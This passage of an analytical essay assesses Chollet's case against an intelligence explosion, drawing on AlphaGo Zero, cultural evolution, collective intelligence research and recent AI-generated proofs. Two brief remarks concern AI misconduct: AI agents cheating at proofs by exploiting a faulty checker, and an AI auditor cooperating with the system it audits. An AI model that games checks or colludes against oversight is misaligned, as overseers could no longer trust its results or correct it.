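Yudkowsky again uses coin flips to discuss the octopus. The brain's control of movement might be like a fixed guess that a coin lands heads 73% of the time, or like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 73% but adjusts with each new flip. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's estimate will be about 13% after a thousand more flips and under 8% after ten thousand. Which comparison fits the brain is an empirical question. Either way, knowing that a mind needs some experience of a new body doesn't tell us whether it needs three days or thirty years.

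### Is the environment the bottleneck?

The second premise is hard to dispute. In AI Podcast Clips' *What is Intelligence?*, Chollet calls computer science superhuman because, as an institution, it solves problems that no individual could. But a machine could contain knowledge that lies outside human brains. Developers can train a model in months on more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

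The argument depends mainly on its third premise. Chollet argues that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and they mostly don't. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words, could have achieved little by modern standards. Chollet says Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time. Otherwise, he says, Einstein would have remained a patent clerk, just as many equally clever people remain in ordinary jobs.

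The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted part of this argument in a December 2017 blog post. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, and mentioned William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later lived in obscurity. But Barak thinks that simulating average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate science. He also thinks science has long been accelerating because discoveries provide tools for further discoveries. He expects this to continue through better tools rather than simulated people, so he agrees with Chollet more about the source of progress than about its possible speed.

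Yudkowsky objects that differences among people are too small to show what a much better mind could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and it could not have contained complex new machinery. If an ability needs ten genetic parts and half the population has each one, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal in a species, and people differ mainly in details. Chollet's reasoning would also have misled someone observing chimpanzees, because even the cleverest chimpanzee does not build rockets, but people have travelled to the Moon.

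The chimpanzee example shows that the range of intelligence within one species doesn't limit other minds. But people 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do and couldn't reach the Moon either, so getting there required culture as well as brains.

How much a better brain helps depends on how brain and environment combine. Suppose a person's brain rates 8 and their environment rates 4. If the lower number sets the limit, the person achieves 4, and doubling the brain's rating changes nothing. If the two numbers multiply, the person achieves 32, and doubling the brain's rating raises this to 64. Chollet's conclusion requires something like the first rule. The strong link between children's test scores and their later examination results is only moderate evidence against that rule, because children with high scores may also have better homes and schools. The much weaker link between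 test scores and job performance fits his view better.

The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) supports the bottleneck argument with the history of the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. Plants for producing uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. This illustrates well why a group of geniuses can't replace a factory, but a share of the budget doesn't measure how much better thinking could have saved. A more efficient way to enrich uranium would have come from scientists and reduced the cost of those plants.

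Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that an improved agent can't improve its surroundings. People can improve theirs, since they built the culture that Chollet describes. Yudkowsky asks why a more powerful mind couldn't quickly use up the opportunities available today and so create new ones. Such a mind would still have to wait for experiments and construction.

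### AlphaGo Zero

The standard counterexample to Chollet comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory, and it appeared a month before his essay. People have built up knowledge of Go over thousands of years, and Yudkowsky doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent that knowledge alone and then beat a professional.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), described a program from the company DeepMind that did better than that. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It learned as follows:

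1. A neural network with random settings looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. This search usually finds stronger moves than the network suggests by itself.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the moves the search preferred and the actual winners.
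5. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

The first version trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A second version, with a larger network, trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

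| Program | Trained on human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 Elo points above AlphaGo Master, which predicts about 87 wins in 100 games. It won 89. AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

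Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on games between people. This network predicted human players' moves better, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. The self-taught program rediscovered standard opening sequences in the corners of the board and later abandoned some for previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

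The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Silver and colleagues overstated their claim to have started from a blank slate. They list what they built in: the rules, a scoring method, a network suited to a square grid and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing important. They also supplied the search method, which drew on years of other people's research.

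Civilisation supplied the chips, the mathematics and the seventeen people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper, so the program doesn't show that an agent can do without a civilisation. But civilisation supplied almost none of the program's knowledge of how to play Go well, and this single program still overtook everything people had learned about playing it. This refutes the general principle that no single agent can get much further on a problem than human civilisation has.

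A defender of Chollet could point out how much the program practiced. At ten games a day, a person would need over 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games, and so much practice counts against the program by the standard of *On the Measure of Intelligence*. This is a fair objection to how efficiently the program learned, but it matters less to Good's argument, which depends on machines being good at designing machines, however much practice they had.

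### How far Go resembles open-ended problems

Go suits this method unusually well. The program can compute exactly what a move will do to the board, so it can practise millions of times without touching the outside world. Every game has a clear winner, and because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always at the right level. Silver and colleagues write that their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Finding a cure for a disease has none of these features, since nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body.

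When his interviewer raised Go, Chollet said that explosive growth in ability at a specific kind of task is probably possible "to some extent". So the disagreement is about how many problems resemble Go, and whether success at those improves performance on the rest.

Computers can check mathematical proofs and test programs, and AI systems have advanced fastest in mathematics and programming. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, because it can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because it has many measurable results, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Discoveries in AI research also carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, for translation,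 and it also worked for generating images.

That is a plausible way for success on checkable problems to carry over to other problems, and AI research is the case that matters most to Good's argument. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat. Her objection is serious, since AI agents have cheated even at mathematical proof by exploiting a faulty checker.

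Yudkowsky asked why an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake people at reasoning and science as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. Current systems instead learned first from enormous amounts of human writing and then practised on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to how AlphaGo Lee began. Chollet was therefore right that culture would matter a great deal to general ability, even though AlphaGo Zero didn't need it to learn Go.

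### Three claims about society

Writers on both sides often run together three claims, which a surgeon's work can illustrate:

- *Society is needed to develop intelligence.* The surgeon had to learn from teachers and books.
- *Society is needed to exercise intelligence.* The surgeon can't operate without nurses, instruments and electricity.
- *Intelligence is a property of the society.* The hospital, and not the surgeon, is what has the ability to cure patients.

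Intelligence could depend on society for both its development and its use and still belong to the individual. A surgeon stranded on an island keeps the skill but can't use it. If a machine needs society only to develop its intelligence, a developer can train it on human culture once and then copy it. If it also needs society to use that intelligence, every copy will need laboratories, money or permission to act. The individual agent is the wrong thing to improve only if intelligence belongs to the society itself.

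The example of feral children is relevant to the first claim, and that of Einstein the patent clerk to the second, but neither supports the third. Chollet's terms also allow for an individual quantity, because he says that a person without a suitable problem has "potential intelligence", meaning the performance of the brain. Good's argument could be rewritten as a claim about potential intelligence, but it would then need evidence that machines with more of it actually achieve more, which is a question about the second claim.

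### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), who later analysed Good's argument, offer a way to decide whether something outside the head is part of a mind. They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

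Clark and Chalmers then extend this to beliefs, a step the philosopher Brie Gertler calls more contentious. In their example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it. The notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can easily access its contents and trusts them automatically. They add, less confidently, that he must have consciously accepted the information at some earlier time.

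A sceptic can reply that depending on something doesn't make it part of a mind. People need oxygen to think, but they don't count it as part of their minds. The conditions of access and trust are meant to exclude such cases, but where to draw the line is partly a choice.

Even if Otto's notebook meets the conditions for being part of his mind, the result is a larger individual, made up of Otto and his notebook, not a mind that belongs to society. Civilisation as a whole meets the same conditions poorly. A scientist never opens most of the world's journals, can't always get hold of them and shouldn't trust them automatically. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail too, though they allowed that one partner in an unusually close couple might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto.

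An AI system's stored memory qualifies as part of an agent's mind more easily than a library does. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. If such memory belongs to the agent, the agent extends beyond its weights, but a designer can still improve it. The extended mind thesis is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion.

Ant colonies support the third claim better than Otto does. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) attributes a colony's problem-solving to its network of chemical trails rather than to the intelligence of individual ants. No single ant can solve the problems that the colony solves. But unlike ants, each person has a good deal of ability, so although a company can solve problems that none of its staff could solve alone, it can still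 do better by hiring more able staff.

### A plural intelligence explosion

In the current version of Chollet's view, an intelligence explosion may happen, but not through one enormous mind improving itself. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next explosion to come from billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together and against each other, with intelligence "growing like a city".

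They first argue from history that larger social groups made primates more intelligent, that language then let knowledge accumulate across generations, and that writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any person's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the system did for the economy, so the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

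Their claim that none of these earlier explosions was an upgrade to individual brains is too strong. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and Yudkowsky takes their growth over the last few million years as evidence that larger brains were an advantage. Social life may have made larger brains useful, but in that case brains and societies grew together. The argument is sounder for writing and bureaucracy, which changed what people could do without any comparable change in the brain.

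Their other argument comes from reasoning models. In earlier work with colleagues, Evans and Agüera y Arcas found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct each other, even though training rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems rose. This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that intelligence needs a society, because the debate takes place within one model. The results could equally show that a single agent can question and correct its own reasoning.

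Bringing many agents together doesn't automatically produce a capable group either. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 98.4% of the test questions posted there got no comments. On the 35 that did, the agents' joint answers were right three times (8.6%), while leading models working alone were right five to seven times (14.3% to 20%). The sample is small, and the result is weak evidence about organised groups of agents because these agents hardly interacted.

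### When many copies are one agent

A large collective of AI copies can be one agent or a society, depending partly on how the copies work together. A thousand copies fit the ordinary definition of an agent if they share a memory, a goal and a plan, but not if they negotiate for rival customers. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that copies itself, gives each copy part of the task and then recombines the results, an arrangement that could count as either.

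AlphaGo Zero was already a mild case of this, although people usually describe it as one program that taught itself. It played 4.9 million games in three days of training. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, one copy would have needed some 12 years, so around 1,500 games must have been running at once.

Yudkowsky answers the brain-in-jar charge by saying that only coherent behaviour matters, which removes much of the disagreement. If organising copies better counts as improving the agent, then a society of AI systems that designs a better society of AI systems fits Good's argument. Evans and colleagues would call the same process plural and social.

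The number of minds in a system still affects what it can do. Suppose 101 agents vote on yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that all make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Genewein and colleagues say that human organisations gain both from working in parallel and from specialists with different strengths. Copies can clearly work in parallel, but whether they can also have different strengths, perhaps by starting from different instructions, is an open research question.

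Groups can also waste their members' ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat an online team of thousands of players, guided by four strong ones. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their abilities poorly because speech carries so little information between brains, though the game tested only one way of organising a team. Machines that exchange memories directly might do better.

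Evans and colleagues also warn that fear of a single dominant mind could lead governments to regulate a technology that may never exist. They want as much work on institutions for AI agents as on the agents themselves, with some systems checking others, as courts check governments. That advice makes sense if the agents have different goals, but it offers less protection if they are copies with the same goal, because an auditor might make the same mistake as the system it audits, or cooperate with it.

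Chollet's argument depends partly on how much results improve when better AI agents replace worse ones while the people, laboratories and institutions around them stay the same, which no definition can settle. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of the system. If they do, the speed of human decisions could limit the whole system, however good the AI agents become. If AI agents took over most of the human roles, a designer could improve nearly the whole society at once by improving the agents.

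## Evidence on what makes individuals and groups more capable

If Chollet is right, people with similar brains should achieve far more in better surroundings, while a better brain alone should add little. Studies of schooling, culture and teams can test the first prediction. The second is hard to test on people because nobody can redesign a brain, but it is easier to test on AI agents, which developers regularly replace with better ones.

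### A century of rising IQ scores

Performance on IQ tests rose through the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise doesn't show in ordinary scores because test publishers keep resetting the average to 100. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. Between 1909 and 2013, overall scores rose by about 0.28 points a year, or roughly 30 points in total. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on tests of reasoning, such as continuing a number series, and by 0.21 on tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary.

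The average person of 1909 would score about 70 on an IQ test by the norms of 2013, and half the population would score lower. Psychologists today treat scores below about 70 as a possible sign of intellectual disability. Yet the people of 1909 ran farms, factories and governments, so the 30-point gain since then can't mean the same thing as a 30-point difference between two people today.

Genes can't have changed enough in a century to explain the rise in IQ scores. The timing also points to living conditions, since scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars and 0.21 during World War II. Flynn attributed the rise to people learning to think in abstract categories. Someone in 1900 might have said that dogs and rabbits go together because you hunt rabbits with dogs, but the correct answer on the test is that both are mammals.

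The rise in scores may not reflect a rise in *g*. Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains on the tests they considered most closely related to *g*, but they put vocabulary in that group and ranked reasoning tests lowest, which many psychologists would dispute. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues checked more strictly, using five data sets. If only the underlying abilities had risen, each test's scores should have risen in proportion to how much the test depends on those abilities. The gains didn't follow that pattern in any of the five, so some of the rise must be specific to particular tests.

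The gains have also slowed, and in some countries scores have fallen. Pietschnig and Voracek found almost no rise in knowledge scores after 1987, and they cite signs of decline in Denmark and Finland. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported that scores of Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. Comparing brothers showed the same rise and fall, so it didn't come from some kinds of family having more children than others. Surroundings can evidently lower scores as well as raise them.

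### Schooling

In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. The gain depends on whom researchers compare. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* lists the three estimates.

| Comparison | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
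| Children just old enough to start school, and children just too young | 5.23 points |
| Pupils who had to stay an extra year, and pupils who didn't | 2.06 points |
| People with the same earlier test score, some of whom then took more education | 1.20 points |

The best evidence on the effects of schooling comes from cases where chance decides who gets more of it. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with different areas making the change at different times in an essentially random order. Researchers compared the later test scores of over 100,000 men and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*.

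The 1.20-point estimate from higher education is less secure. Suppose two eighteen-year-olds both score 110. One comes from a group that averages 115 and goes to university, and the other from a group that averages 95 and goes straight to work. Test scores contain some luck, so each person's true level is probably a little closer to their group's average. If luck accounts for a tenth of the variation within each group, the best estimates are 110.5 and 108.5. Their scores on a later test would differ by two points even if university had taught the student nothing.

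Schooling seems to raise test scores, but it may not raise *g*. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took a range of tests at about 70. People with more education did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted. Gains in particular skills fitted the results better than a gain in *g* that improved every skill. Their schooling was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the Norwegian reform.

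Even so, the gains apparently lasted for half a century after most of these people left school. Individuals kept the improvement from the education society gave them, which counts against the idea that intelligence belongs only to society.

### Practice that doesn't spread

One student raised the number of digits he could repeat after a single hearing from 7 to 79 in about 230 hours of practice. K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported in 1980 that he did it by grouping the digits into running times and other familiar numbers. When they switched him from digits to letters, he could remember about six.

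Working-memory training usually makes people better at the task they practise, but there is little convincing evidence that it improves their reasoning. In the *n*-back task, a person watches a stream of items and says whether each one matches the item *n* places earlier. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that practising a double version of this task improved scores on reasoning tests. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues compared people who practised the task with people who practised searching for objects on a screen. The first group became much better at the *n*-back task, but neither group improved on intelligence tests. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 145 comparisons and found no convincing evidence that working-memory training improves reasoning or schoolwork when the comparison group also does some kind of training.

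Working-memory scores correlate strongly with IQ, so these failures suggest that raising one ability need not raise others correlated with it. Chalmers's argument relies on such links. However, the training may have taught people tricks without enlarging their working memory. A real enlargement could still have broad effects, and developers can give a machine more memory directly.

### How a larger group could preserve more skills

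In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a group's size affects how complicated its technology can be, even if everyone's brain stays the same. In his model, each new generation copies its most skilled elder. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of these. The next generation then copies that person. The change in skill per generation is

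−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *β* is how much copies vary. If *α* is 7 and *β* is 1, a group of 1,000 gains about 0.5 per generation, while a group of 400 loses about 0.4. The break-even size is about 620.

The formula also shows that better learners can make up for a smaller population. If people copy more accurately, so that *α* falls from 7 to 6, the break-even size drops to about 230. That helps as much as multiplying the population by 2.7. Both individuals and societies matter in Henrich's model, although people often cite it as a reason to credit societies instead of individuals.

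Critics question the model's assumptions. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that people in small societies learn largely from their parents. If they learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference in the model. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that even a little copying of the best elder is enough. If learners do this a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the break-even population size is the same. Their reply is the stronger argument, because people clearly do learn some skills from admired experts. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) raise a more damaging problem in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, where they found that population size matters much less if a skill's complexity depends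 on how its parts interact, not just on how hard it is to copy.

### Laboratory generations

Experimenters can imitate cultural change by having each group of volunteers learn from the one before. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues asked people to recreate a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. People who could learn from five members of the previous group improved over ten generations, while those who could learn from only one didn't. A second experiment began with experts at tying knots, and the skill declined faster when each learner had only one teacher.

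In a similar study, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of different sizes. Derex's team concluded that larger groups did better, but Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the answer depends on whether one analyses individuals or groups. Both conclusions can be true. If each of two people has a 30% chance of keeping a skill, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them keeps it. If each of sixteen people has only a 20% chance, there is a 97% chance that at least one does.

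An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result to the image-editing experiment. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students each built a plane after studying planes from the previous generation.

| Planes each student studied | Change in flight distance by the eighth generation |
|---|---|
| One | 1.21 metres farther |
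| Two | 0.22 metres farther |
| Four | 0.23 metres shorter |

Students in the plane experiment had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, and those who saw more planes copied less accurately. In the image-editing and knot-tying experiments, learners could concentrate on the most successful teacher. So extra people seem to help if learners can find the best example, and may hinder them if they can't. In the plane experiment, people who each built eight planes alone improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the best chain of eight people.

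History News Network quotes Henrich's conclusion from the image-editing and knot-tying experiments that for complex tools "it's better to be social than smart". The experiments can't establish that, because they varied how many people each learner could copy but not how intelligent the learners were.

### Oceania and Tasmania

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), in which Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact and counted the parts in each tool. In Matt Ridley's examples, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as sixteen.

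Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 250 times as many people (275,000) but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool (71). Some smaller populations also had more kinds of tool than larger ones. Yap had 43 with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000.

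Results from other societies are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and only two supported population size. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covered 40 groups, and population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools. Neither study took specialisation into account. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths, who would make better tools even if Henrich's model were wrong.

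Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies counted everyone in a population, while the theory is about how many people share information. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers also measure contact between groups. The surveys cited in *Expanding the causal menu* found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

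Tasmania is the original example of a society losing complex technology because it became too small, but on present evidence it is a poor one. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, and Henrich argued that its small, isolated population then lost complex skills. Vaesen and colleagues reply that Tasmanians are known to have given up only one kind of tool, the bone point, which was easy to make. They kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich and colleagues postponed discussing Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

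### A general factor for groups

Teams might have a general ability of their own, as people seem to. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, various tasks, such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which Woolley's team called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variance. It correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking.

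These correlations would imply that replacing a team's members with more intelligent ones barely improves the team. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in three studies in 2017 and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from turn-taking. The two results differ so much that neither reliably predicts how much more intelligent members would improve a team.

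In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued that the factor explains too little of the variation on most tasks to count as a general ability, and that groups which made little effort could have produced much of the correlation between tasks. A few such groups can have a large effect. Suppose that scores on two tasks are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores 30 points lower on both. The scores will then correlate at 0.45 across all the groups.

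A much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong evidence for a general factor that also predicted performance on other tasks. The best predictor of this factor was how well members worked together, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. Working together well presumably includes trying hard, so this result doesn't fully answer Credé and Howardson's objection. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed the same groups and divided the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning.

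Individual skill mattered in the pooled data, so more skilled members should still help a group. But an organisation that improves its members' skills but not their teamwork may miss the larger gain.

### Kasparov against the world

In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game against an online team of more than 50,000 players. Each side had a day for every move, and the team voted on its moves after reading suggestions from its four experts. Kasparov won in 62 moves, but the game took him four months and, by his account, more effort than any other he had played.

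The game shows that one exceptional person can beat a very large group with the same books and computers. But the group also played far better than most of its members could have alone. Much of its strength came from an online forum where players shared analysis and Irina Krush, one of the four experts, combined it.

Chess suits an individual better than many tasks do, because a good move often makes sense only as part of a plan. A group that votes on each move can combine moves from two sound plans into one bad game. Fifty thousand people searching for a lost hiker would not have this problem.

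### Arguments inside a single model

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models (2024) on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 3,700 lifetimes, each with 70 years of reading, to read that much. Evans and colleagues therefore describe a model's parameters as a compressed residue of human communication.

Models may also have learned from people how to argue. Evans and colleagues cite debates inside reasoning models, a finding from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). That study compared two reasoning models with several ordinary ones on 8,262 problems. Changes of approach and self-answered questions were much more common in the reasoning models' output, even after allowing for the length of their reasoning.

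Kim and colleagues tested whether this helps in a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity associated with conversational words such as "Oh!", then varied its strength while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

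They also trained small models on such puzzles. One model, rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting, improved from near zero to about 58%, and its output came to include more questioning and contradiction of its own statements. They first trained another model on examples written as conversations. After 40 steps of puzzle training, it solved 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for a model first trained on the same problems written as monologues.

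The benefit may come from extra checking rather than from anything social. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its work about six more times per puzzle, which would help a solitary thinker too. The models were trained on a great deal of human conversation, which may have given them the habit of debate, but a developer can now strengthen that habit by changing one model.

### When several AI agents beat one

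Anthropic reported in 2025 that, on its internal tests, a research system with one lead AI agent and several assistant agents did 90% better than a single agent. But such systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a related test, token use explained most of the differences in performance. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work among agents.

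*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by a team largely from Google and MIT, made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and groups similar budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts, a group with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the ones before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Groups helped little or hurt performance once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time.

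That last result favours improving the individual agent, at least for 2025 models. If a better agent needs less help from others, the value of a group falls as its members improve. But developers can move to harder tasks, where even the better agent often fails, and newer models may also work together better.

### The 2026 proofs

The closest thing to a test of Chollet's second prediction comes from mathematics, where a new solver can start from the same published work as everyone else. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Researchers worked on it for more than twenty years, and in 2018 some proved a weaker version that many considered halfway there. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's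 proof of the full conjecture. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

The AI system got further than the rest of the field had, using the same conjecture, definitions and partial results. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it built on human knowledge and went beyond it. If the surroundings had been what limited progress, a better solver should have made little difference, so the result counts against Chollet's view that improving the agent alone can't achieve much. It is also stronger evidence for Good's argument than a win at Go, because a proof is original research.

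The comparison has limits. The system may have used more computing time on the problem than the equivalent of all the human effort, and it may have consisted of many agents working together, in which case a society of machines did the work. Successes also attract more attention than failed attempts. Mathematicians, unlike drug designers, don't have to wait for trials.

Some of the year's results still needed human work. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. People had also posed the problem and developed the earlier methods, but coming up with the main ideas, one of the hardest steps, no longer required a person.
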